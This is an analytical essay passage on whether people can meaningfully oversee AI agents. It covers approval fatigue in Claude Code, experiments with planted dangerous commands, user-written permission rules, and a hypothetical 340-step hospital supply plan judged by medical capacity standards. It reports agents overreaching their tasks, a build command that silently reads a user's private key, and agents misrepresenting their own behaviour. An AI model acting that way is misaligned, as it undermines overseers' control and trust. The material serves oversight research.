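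Some evidence, though not strong, suggests that receiving more alerts causes fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a finding by Ancker and colleagues that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and busier wards. The timing of alerts also matters. A doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* opens a patient's chart "with a very specific goal", and so quickly dismisses an alert at that moment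 about updating the patient's resuscitation status.

Researchers have seldom measured fatigue itself. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue measurably, using the number of alerts as a proxy, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should reduce attention to every kind of alert. If doctors override one kind much more than another, they may instead be misjudging how serious that kind is, and fewer alerts might not help. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. O'Sullivan and colleagues found only five studies that looked at patient outcomes, so nobody knows how much harm the overrides do.

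### Anthropic's planted commands

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software for programmers. In its manual mode, it asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts at the time. By August 2026 they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explained why an automated reviewer would replace most of the prompts. As with drug alerts, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

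The company therefore tested people on a command that they should have refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The automated reviewer, a language model that checks each action against the user's instructions and a list of forbidden kinds of action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. The testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

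Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Programmers might look harder at a command that threatened their own code. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with fatigue. But even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue from the session can't explain most of the failure. Testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts from months of ordinary work. The fall may also be partly a selection effect, if testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

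The 89 per cent figure probably overstates the reviewer's ability, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, the reviewer missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistook a remark by the user for permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic warned that the reviewer was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, though the testers' results suggest that few people review carefully.

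Even an alert approver would miss some dangers. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents that misused files or could be made to. They describe an agent that asks to build a program containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it would let the component read the user's private login key. The user could read the prompt repeatedly and still approve it. Harmful approvals may therefore result from missing information rather than fatigue, in which case a rested approver would do no better.

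### Refusing plans but not actions

Anthropic's usage figures suggest that the same people can pay attention when they are asked to approve a plan instead of a single action. Users rejected only 3 per cent of individual actions but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan usually appears before the work starts and describes it in words, so a programmer can tell whether it matches what she has just asked for. A prompt about a single command interrupts her while she is doing something else.

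The two figures measure different things, though. A user may reject a plan because she wants a different layout, but she usually refuses a command because she thinks it is harmful. The 39 per cent shows that users read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

When prompts come too often, many users avoid them altogether. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. About half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

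### When people write their own rules

Letting people settle most questions in advance might help if the problem is volume. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven overreached, such as by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

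The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. Before the day began, the third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
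|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate for overreaching actions in prompts | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 had gone through automatically because of an "allow" rule.

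Volume can't explain this result, since the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Eighteen prompts, which took about two and a half minutes in all, are also too few to tire anyone. People who have written rules may relax because they feel they have already set the limits, but Yan did not collect their reasons. The prompts also reached only people who had chosen "ask", so Yan's count of approvals left out stricter people who had chosen "never".

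Some of the approvals weren't mistakes. When the agent asked 31 people in the third group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed, and they may have been glad of the call. It is harder to justify the approvals of the 17 out of 23 people who let the agent read private messages that no task required. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, so an approver's feeling of control is a poor guide to how well she is protecting herself.

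In the automated-review group, the model correctly identified every overreaching action, but people still approved nearly half of them. An automated reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person can therefore lose much of its advantage when that person decides.

### Months of reviewing

An hour-long experiment can't show how people's reviewing changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pieces of code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent.

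Another possible explanation is that the agents got better, which Yu and colleagues could not rule out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They did find that the submissions weren't getting shorter and that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the date did. Reviewers of human-written code in the same projects became less likely to approve it over the period, so the projects weren't becoming more lenient in general.

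Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments favours habituation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That inference is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which they attribute to a growing queue rather than slower reading. The data fit both reviewers who are tired and reviewers who sensibly comment less on better code, and only a check for defects that reviewers let through would distinguish the two.

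Programmers' own accounts make fatigue more plausible. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, a third said they had become less careful over time. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests. Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything".

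These are volunteers' self-reports, and people probably understate their carelessness. About three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so when a request was unexpected. This is a reasonable way to ration attention as long as reviewers can tell which requests are dangerous.

### Two hundred prompts a day

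The effect of these rates depends on how many requests a person handles. Suppose that Priya, an invented programmer, answers 200 approval prompts a day and that one in 1,000 is dangerous. She then meets a dangerous one every five days on average, or 0.2 a day. If she catches 13.6 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she approves the other 86.4 per cent:

0.2 × 0.864 = 0.173 dangerous approvals a day

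That is one about every six working days. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates in Anthropic's experiment.

| Share of dangerous requests caught | Dangerous approvals a day | Working days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.190 | 5.3 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.173 | 5.8 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 0.166 | 6.0 |
| 89% (automated reviewer) | 0.022 | 45 |

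If Priya stayed as fresh as she is at the start of a session, the time between her mistakes would grow by less than a day. Rest breaks alone won't solve the problem if people already miss five out of six dangers when they start.

Priya could read more carefully if she had the time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who had a full log of what the agent had done took a median of 38.6 seconds over each request and still approved about a third of the unsafe ones. At that speed, 200 prompts a day would take Priya more than two hours. If she can spare only half an hour, she has nine seconds for each.

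Software could instead filter the requests before Priya sees them. Suppose it refers 89 per cent of the dangerous requests to her, along with 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones, the rate at which Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked ordinary actions in its earlier test. She would see about one request a day, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. She would have time to read each one and a good reason to be suspicious. But Yan's second group worked under similar conditions, with only ten prompts, seven of which overreached, and still approved nearly half of those seven. Priya would also need to know why the software had stopped a request, which the people in Yan's study were not told.

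### Does a tired approver lack capacity?

Late one afternoon, Priya approves a dangerous command without taking in what it does. She almost certainly has capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, because a person lacks capacity only if they have an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and ordinary boredom and tiredness are neither. Temporary panic was enough in *Re MB*, but the panic left the woman unable to decide, whereas Priya could have decided if she had reread the prompt.

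A purely functional test ignores why a person failed to understand or weigh a decision, so Priya arguably lacked capacity under it. She did not understand what the command would do, and she did not weigh it against anything. A doctor would not accept a patient's agreement to surgery in that state.

Whether Priya passes a functional test of capacity depends on the test conditions, and an assessor is supposed to choose the most favourable ones. If the assessor can stop Priya, explain the command and ask her about it after a break, Priya will pass. If Priya has to judge the command in nine seconds, after 150 others, she will probably fail, as would most people.

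The second version of the test is too strict to be a test of capacity. Under it, most of Anthropic's testers would lack the capacity to answer an ordinary prompt at work, which violates the condition that most adults must have capacity most of the time. It would also lead to the wrong remedy, because a finding of incapacity normally gives the decision to a surrogate, and a colleague who took over Priya's prompts would soon be as inattentive as she was.

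It is more accurate to say that Priya had capacity but gave an uninformed approval, like a capable patient who signs a consent form without reading it. This description also puts some of the responsibility on whoever set up her work to require 200 responses a day, and it limits what others can infer from her approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what a user wants, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

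However, approvers who are not in a position to use an ability may eventually lose it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the vigilance and skill people need to supervise them. They take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on studies of older kinds of automation, so it does not show how fast programmers lose their skills. If they are right, a holiday would restore Priya's attention but not the knowledge she had stopped using. Some approvers never had that knowledge. A programmer whose agent writes code in a language she has not learned may be unable to judge its commands even when she is rested and has plenty of time.

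## Does any human have the capacity to approve a highly complex AI plan?

When rested, Priya could probably judge any one of her commands, but a plan with hundreds of connected steps may be more than anyone can judge, however rested.

Farah, a hypothetical official, trained as a pharmacist and now runs supplies for a network of nine hospitals. An AI agent has spent a week studying how the hospitals buy and store drugs, and it asks her to approve a 340-step plan. The plan would move most of the stock into one warehouse, replace fourteen local wholesalers with two national ones, and change the rules for reordering almost every drug. The agent forecasts that the network would save £6 million a year and throw away fewer expired drugs. Farah has two days to decide.

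Two of the steps are dangerous together. Step 61 cuts the smallest hospital's reserve of injectable antibiotics from ten days to two. Step 212 sends that hospital's deliveries along a valley road that floods most winters, sometimes for four days. A ten-day reserve would outlast a flood, and a two-day reserve would be enough if the road stayed open.

### Applying the four abilities

Appelbaum and Grisso built their model for patients, so applying it to Farah is an extrapolation. The model is still useful because it separates several problems that people tend to treat as one when they ask whether a human can understand an AI plan.

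Farah can easily express a choice, but she has to make clear what she is choosing. If she approves the warehouse but not the new wholesalers, and the agent can record only "approved", the record doesn't reflect her choice. If the agent starts work because she missed the deadline, she hasn't expressed a choice.

To show understanding, Farah would explain the plan in her own words, as a patient does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose something similar for researchers whose AI systems write their code and run their experiments. Independent auditors would question the researchers responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI. The researchers would need to know the design and process thoroughly and be familiar with the results, but they wouldn't be expected to explain a model's inner workings better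 than others in the industry can.

By that standard, Farah passes if she can explain which drugs move where, why one warehouse might be better than nine stores, which steps she couldn't reverse, and what would happen to the wards if the warehouse shut for three days. She doesn't need to know how the model produced its forecasts. She may still miss the flood. Reading 340 steps at a minute each would take her less than six hours, but the steps form 57,630 pairs (340 × 339 ÷ 2), and checking those at ten seconds each would take 160 hours, or four working weeks. She can skip most pairs because their steps are unrelated, but a stock rule and a delivery route 151 steps apart also look unrelated.

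To meet the standard for appreciation, Farah has to believe that this polished plan may be wrong and that she may be unable to tell. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the checks fail, or silently defective, meaning that the checks missed the problem. People readily noticed the failures they could see, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect. The study didn't test hospital plans, but Farah's plan also contains a silent defect.

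*Cognitive forcing* tools, which make people stop and think before they accept an AI system's answer, may not help her either. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that such safeguards assume people recognise when a task is beyond their ability. An assessor could test this by asking Farah which parts of the plan she would want somebody else to check, and pass her if she can name some. But the test should not require her to know her limits exactly. Most people are overconfident about something, so requiring accurate self-knowledge would fail for the same reason as requiring people to forecast their own feelings accurately.

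To show that she can reason about the plan, Farah has to compare it with doing nothing and with a smaller change, and say how each would affect what she cares about, such as the patients' treatment and the budget. She may give weight to the agent's recommendation, as patients do with their doctors' advice, if she has some reason to think it reliable. She should also consider that the agent might not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. It would be a good sign if she could say what discovery would make her refuse.

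Under any reasonable scoring, Farah could pass on all four abilities and still approve steps 61 and 212. One might conclude that she lacked capacity, as anyone would, that she had capacity, as patients do, or that the problem was something other than her capacity.

### The case that nobody qualifies

Writers who disagree about how to judge patients' capacity seem to agree that Farah lacks the capacity to approve the plan. On the risk-ability scale, she needs more ability because thousands of patients are in danger. Mellgard and Gligorov would ignore the danger but raise the threshold because the decision is so complex. Those who keep the standard fixed still require a person to understand and weigh whatever the decision involves, and this one involves more than anyone can hold in mind. A cleverer official would hardly do better, since 57,630 pairs would also be too many for them to consider.

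AI researchers, including Paul Christiano, anticipated a problem of this kind. They call it scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose output is beyond human comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm people long before it becomes incomprehensible. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who said he barely looks at raw code any more. They also discuss a proposed threshold of understanding below which human oversight is empty, and hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

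This argument seems to prove too much. No minister understands every line of a health budget, and no board understands every contract in a merger, yet few people think their approvals are void. The best reply to this comparison is that human staff worked through each part of the budget and can answer for it. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) explains well, a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The failure is to approve something "whose grounds nobody could retrieve if they tried".

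That reply is convincing, but it replaces the claim that people lack the ability to approve the plan with the claim that nobody has done the work that would make their approval worth having.

On Buchanan and Brock's account, the capacity threshold identifies who needs a surrogate. A threshold that everyone fails can't separate people who need one from people who don't. The fact that everyone fails could still be a reason to reject the plan, but it would be clearer to present that as an objection to the plan.

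### The case that ordinary competent people qualify

Almost no patient could perform the operation she agrees to or explain how the anaesthetic works. Her consent is still valid, because she only needs to understand in broad terms what the surgeon will do and what may go wrong. If that is enough for brain surgery, it is hard to see why Farah must master 340 steps for buying and storing drugs.

Patients also accept unknown risks, so unknown dangers in an AI plan need not invalidate the comparison with medical consent. LSU Law's *Unknowable Risks* gives three conditions for accepting such risks. The risk must be unknown, or so improbable that nobody has linked it to the procedure. The patient must know that the disclosed risks are not the only possible ones. The medical reason for the treatment must also be sound, because a patient can't accept the risks of a negligent recommendation.

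Farah could easily meet the second condition if the agent's summary said that its list of risks was incomplete, but the other two are harder to meet. Anyone with a map and the last few winters' records could have predicted a flood on the valley road, so it is not an unknown risk. Nobody has ever carried out Farah's plan, whereas a patient has good grounds to think her treatment is sound, because researchers have tested it, regulators have approved the drugs, and her surgeon has done the operation many times and will have to answer for a mistake.

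Patients can therefore give valid consent with no more ability than Farah has, because other people have already done most of the checking for them.

### The case that capacity is the wrong question

If Farah lacked capacity, her deputy or her director would have to decide as her surrogate, and neither would do better with the plan's 340 steps. The only more capable surrogate might be another AI system, but letting it decide would remove the human approval that the network wanted.

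The President's Commission wanted doctors to correct a patient's understanding of her situation before doubting her capacity. Farah was missing one fact, that the smallest hospital will run out of injectable antibiotics if the valley road floods for more than two days. She could have understood that in seconds and refused the plan. Like Priya, she was able to decide but badly informed. A checkpoint that asks only for approval or rejection can't reveal that problem because, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* observes, a person who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it.

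This is the most persuasive of the three positions, but it needs two corrections. One is that a group of people may be a better surrogate. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, a team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on each important aspect. A pharmacist, a transport manager and a contracts lawyer could together understand far more of the plan than Farah can.

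The approver's own ability also still matters at the lower end. Farah would stop at the sentence about the flood because she knows what happens to a patient with blood poisoning who misses two days of antibiotics. An approver who didn't know that might read the same sentence and still accept the plan.

### The experimental-therapy argument

Buchanan and Brock, like some of their opponents, assume that a risky therapy calls for a higher standard of competence because it is often harder to understand. One critique of their sliding scale challenges this assumption on the grounds that, for experimental therapies, it implies either that nobody can ever give informed consent or that patients need less competence than they would to choose among standard therapies.

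The reasoning probably goes like this. Nobody knows all the effects of an experimental drug, so if a patient must understand them all, no patient has capacity. If she must understand only the known effects, she has less to learn than she would about a drug with thirty years of records, so the standard for capacity should be lower.

The critique was about medicine, but the same dilemma arises for Farah. If she must understand every way the steps could interact, nobody can approve the plan. If she must understand only the interactions that somebody has examined, a plan becomes easier to approve when its makers examine fewer of them. A software company could then reduce the capacity its customers need by testing less, much as a Californian lawyer can reduce the capacity needed to make a trust by drafting a shorter document.

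Approvers can understand that something about a plan is unknown. "Nobody has checked how these steps affect one another" is a simple fact about the plan, and it would make a sensible official much more cautious. The dilemma depends on ignoring such facts. If approvers must understand them, a plan with many unknowns doesn't require an ability beyond their reach, and poor testing doesn't make a plan easier to approve.

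Some bioethicists would not accept this even for patients, arguing that certain treatments leave so much unavoidably unknown that informed consent to them is never possible. Their argument is stronger in Farah's case, because she would be accepting an unknown risk for people nobody has asked, while a patient accepts one to her own body.

That difference also weakens an argument on Farah's side. The inclusivity condition, that most adults must have capacity most of the time, would defeat the claim that nobody qualifies. But it protects adults' freedom to run their own lives, and Farah's decision isn't about her own life. Her authority comes from her job, and the network can attach conditions to it without wronging her. Most adults don't have to be able to meet the standard for a job, such as flying an airliner. Only a weaker version of the condition applies here, which is that a test no possible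 official could pass can't help the network choose which official to appoint.

Farah faces two decisions. The first is whether the plan is safe, which no one can settle by reading it. The second is whether the network should go ahead, given what people have and haven't checked. A competent official can make the second decision if she gets an honest account of the checks. This is an inference from the rule that capacity is specific to a decision, not a study finding. It implies that Farah's signature should record which checks she relied on, and that nobody should treat the signature as evidence that the plan is safe.

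### Able to veto but not to approve

Refusing his cancer operation was the dangerous choice for Joe, but for Farah the dangerous choice is usually approving the plan. If she refuses, the hospitals keep arrangements that have worked for years. On the risk-ability scale, she could therefore have the capacity to veto the plan but not to approve it.

Culver and Gert's objection that both answers need the same understanding is weaker against Farah's case than against Joe's. To reject the plan, she needs to find only one serious fault, but to approve it, she needs good reason to think there are none. If she were 99.9 per cent sure that each of the 340 steps was safe, and the steps were independent, she could be only about 71 per cent sure (0.999^340) that all of them were safe. A veto may therefore need much less understanding than approval, just as Mrs P could refuse every tube without knowing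 how they differed.

Institutions also separate the power to stop something from the power to start it, without implying anything about ability. A junior nurse can halt an operation because a swab is missing, but this does not mean that she could perform one. The network could likewise let Farah's veto alone stop the plan but require a second signature as well as her approval for it to proceed. Den Hartogh's objection to Joe's one-sided authority would not apply to her, since the plan could not go ahead without her approval.

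However, this arrangement depends on refusal being safe, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a contaminated blood thinner from all nine hospitals, and the agent proposes 200 transfers to replace it by morning. Or suppose a computer virus is spreading through the pharmacy system, and the agent proposes disconnecting half the system. If Farah refuses, or spends two days reading the plan, patients may suffer more than they would from a flawed plan.

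Refusing a plan can also do harm when there is no emergency. Suppose that shortages now harm 30 patients a year, and that the new plan would end them but carry a 2 per cent chance each year of a breakdown that harmed 500. The plan would harm 10 patients a year on average, so a veto would lead to an average of 20 more patients being harmed each year. Farah might still reasonably give the breakdown more weight than its average harm. But she also has a personal reason to refuse, because a breakdown would lead to an inquiry and nobody would investigate her veto.

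When approving and refusing a plan are both dangerous, the risk-ability scale raises the requirement for both, and Farah may be unable to do either. The hospitals would then carry on as before, just as if she had vetoed the plan. So letting one person stop a plan makes sense where waiting does little harm. Otherwise, Farah should also have to explain what will happen if she does nothing, which the Mental Capacity Act already treats as relevant information for a patient.

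### Remedies that help the approver and remedies that replace her

One popular remedy is to ask for fewer, better-chosen approvals. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents. The report accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable.

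Farah might then decide a dozen steps herself, such as ending the wholesalers' contracts, and spend an hour on each. That is a much better use of two days, but it doesn't improve her abilities, and for the other 328 steps it replaces her judgment with a rule. Steps 61 and 212 would probably be among the 328 because each looks minor, and grading steps one at a time can't reveal a danger that comes from their combination. Checkpoints also apply only to what the agent does, so none of them would catch a harmful veto.

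Relaxing the rules for an agent that seems reliable takes a longer record than people may expect. An agent whose plans go badly wrong 7 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting through its first 40 plans without trouble (0.93^40 is about 0.055). Forty good plans are some evidence of reliability, but not enough to relax the rules for plans involving a hospital's antibiotics.

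AI-assisted review can either help Farah decide or decide for her, depending on what it shows her. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking facts in AI output. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. An assistant that displayed "low risk, 94 per cent confident" would in practice decide for Farah, whereas one that showed her the flood records for the valley road would be the equivalent of supported decision-making, because she would still make the judgment herself.

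This help doesn't always work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with a model's assistance. The second study recruited more committed participants, let them search the internet freely, and gave some of them a structured procedure for using the model. Neither study found an overall advantage for the structured help. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, and experts thought many of the research guidelines it wrote for participants were unhelpful. In Farah's case, a reviewing model built like the planning model might also overlook the same road.

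Jain and colleagues also found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. This is a good reason to divide the work between them, but the AI replaces the human judge wherever its rating prevails.

Another approach replaces the lone approver with several people. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for tasks beyond any single expert's ability. Experts give partial information, such as which answers are wrong, and a statistical formula combines it to estimate how well an AI system performs. The method evaluates AI systems, not plans, but the network could borrow the idea and divide the 340 steps among specialists. The pharmacist would still approve two days' reserve because it is enough for normal deliveries, the transport manager would approve the valley road because it is the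 shortest route, and neither would check whether the reserve would last through a road closure. Someone has to be responsible for checking how the parts fit together. For example, the transport manager could state how long each route may close, and the pharmacist could check every reserve against that figure.

Carrying out the plan in reversible stages makes each approval less dangerous and gives Farah results to look at. She could try the new reordering rules at two hospitals for three months while keeping the old wholesalers under contract. This is probably the best single remedy for her, because she can understand what happened at two hospitals much better than a forecast for nine. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people should expand what an agent may do only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection, safe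 recovery and human control.

Carrying out a plan in stages has limits too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work when an agent takes consequential and irreversible actions. A wholesaler that loses the hospitals' business may close, and a rollback can't help a patient who has already gone without antibiotics. A summer trial wouldn't test the plan in a flood, and a trial at two large hospitals wouldn't show whether it works at the smallest one.

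The network could also refuse any plan that its staff can't explain. This would improve the approver's understanding by changing the plan rather than the person. The network might ask the agent for a plan of 40 steps and learn that it would save £4 million a year instead of £6 million. The network would then know that a plan its staff could follow costs it £2 million a year in lost savings. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a hidden fault could cost.

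Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so a fluent explanation is not enough. Farah should use it to predict something she can check independently, such as how much of each drug the smallest hospital would hold on a given day.

The comprehension audits would enforce such a rule. If the people responsible for a piece of work couldn't explain it, any release that depended on it would stop until they could. The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits. Audits could therefore reveal a department that routinely approved work it didn't understand, but they would stop Farah's plan only if it happened to be in the sample. They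 might also make her read more carefully, since people who feel accountable for a decision check more. This is a proposal for AI companies, and there are no results yet to show how well it works there or in a hospital.

### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the overseer's ability a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, watch for anomalies, resist trusting them too readily, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

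This sensibly puts the burden on the network, which would have to choose somebody suitable and help her do the job. Farah would not have to prove her capacity. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act is less clear about how much she must understand. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. On a strict reading, the Act might forbid the network to use a planner whose plans nobody could understand, since it could find no competent overseer, while on a lenient reading a trained pharmacist and a stop button might be enough. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter reading. Courts have not had to choose between the two readings because the duties don't apply yet.

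The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. A program that plans drug deliveries doesn't obviously belong to either group, so Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to Farah's plan, although it could harm more people than many of the systems they cover.
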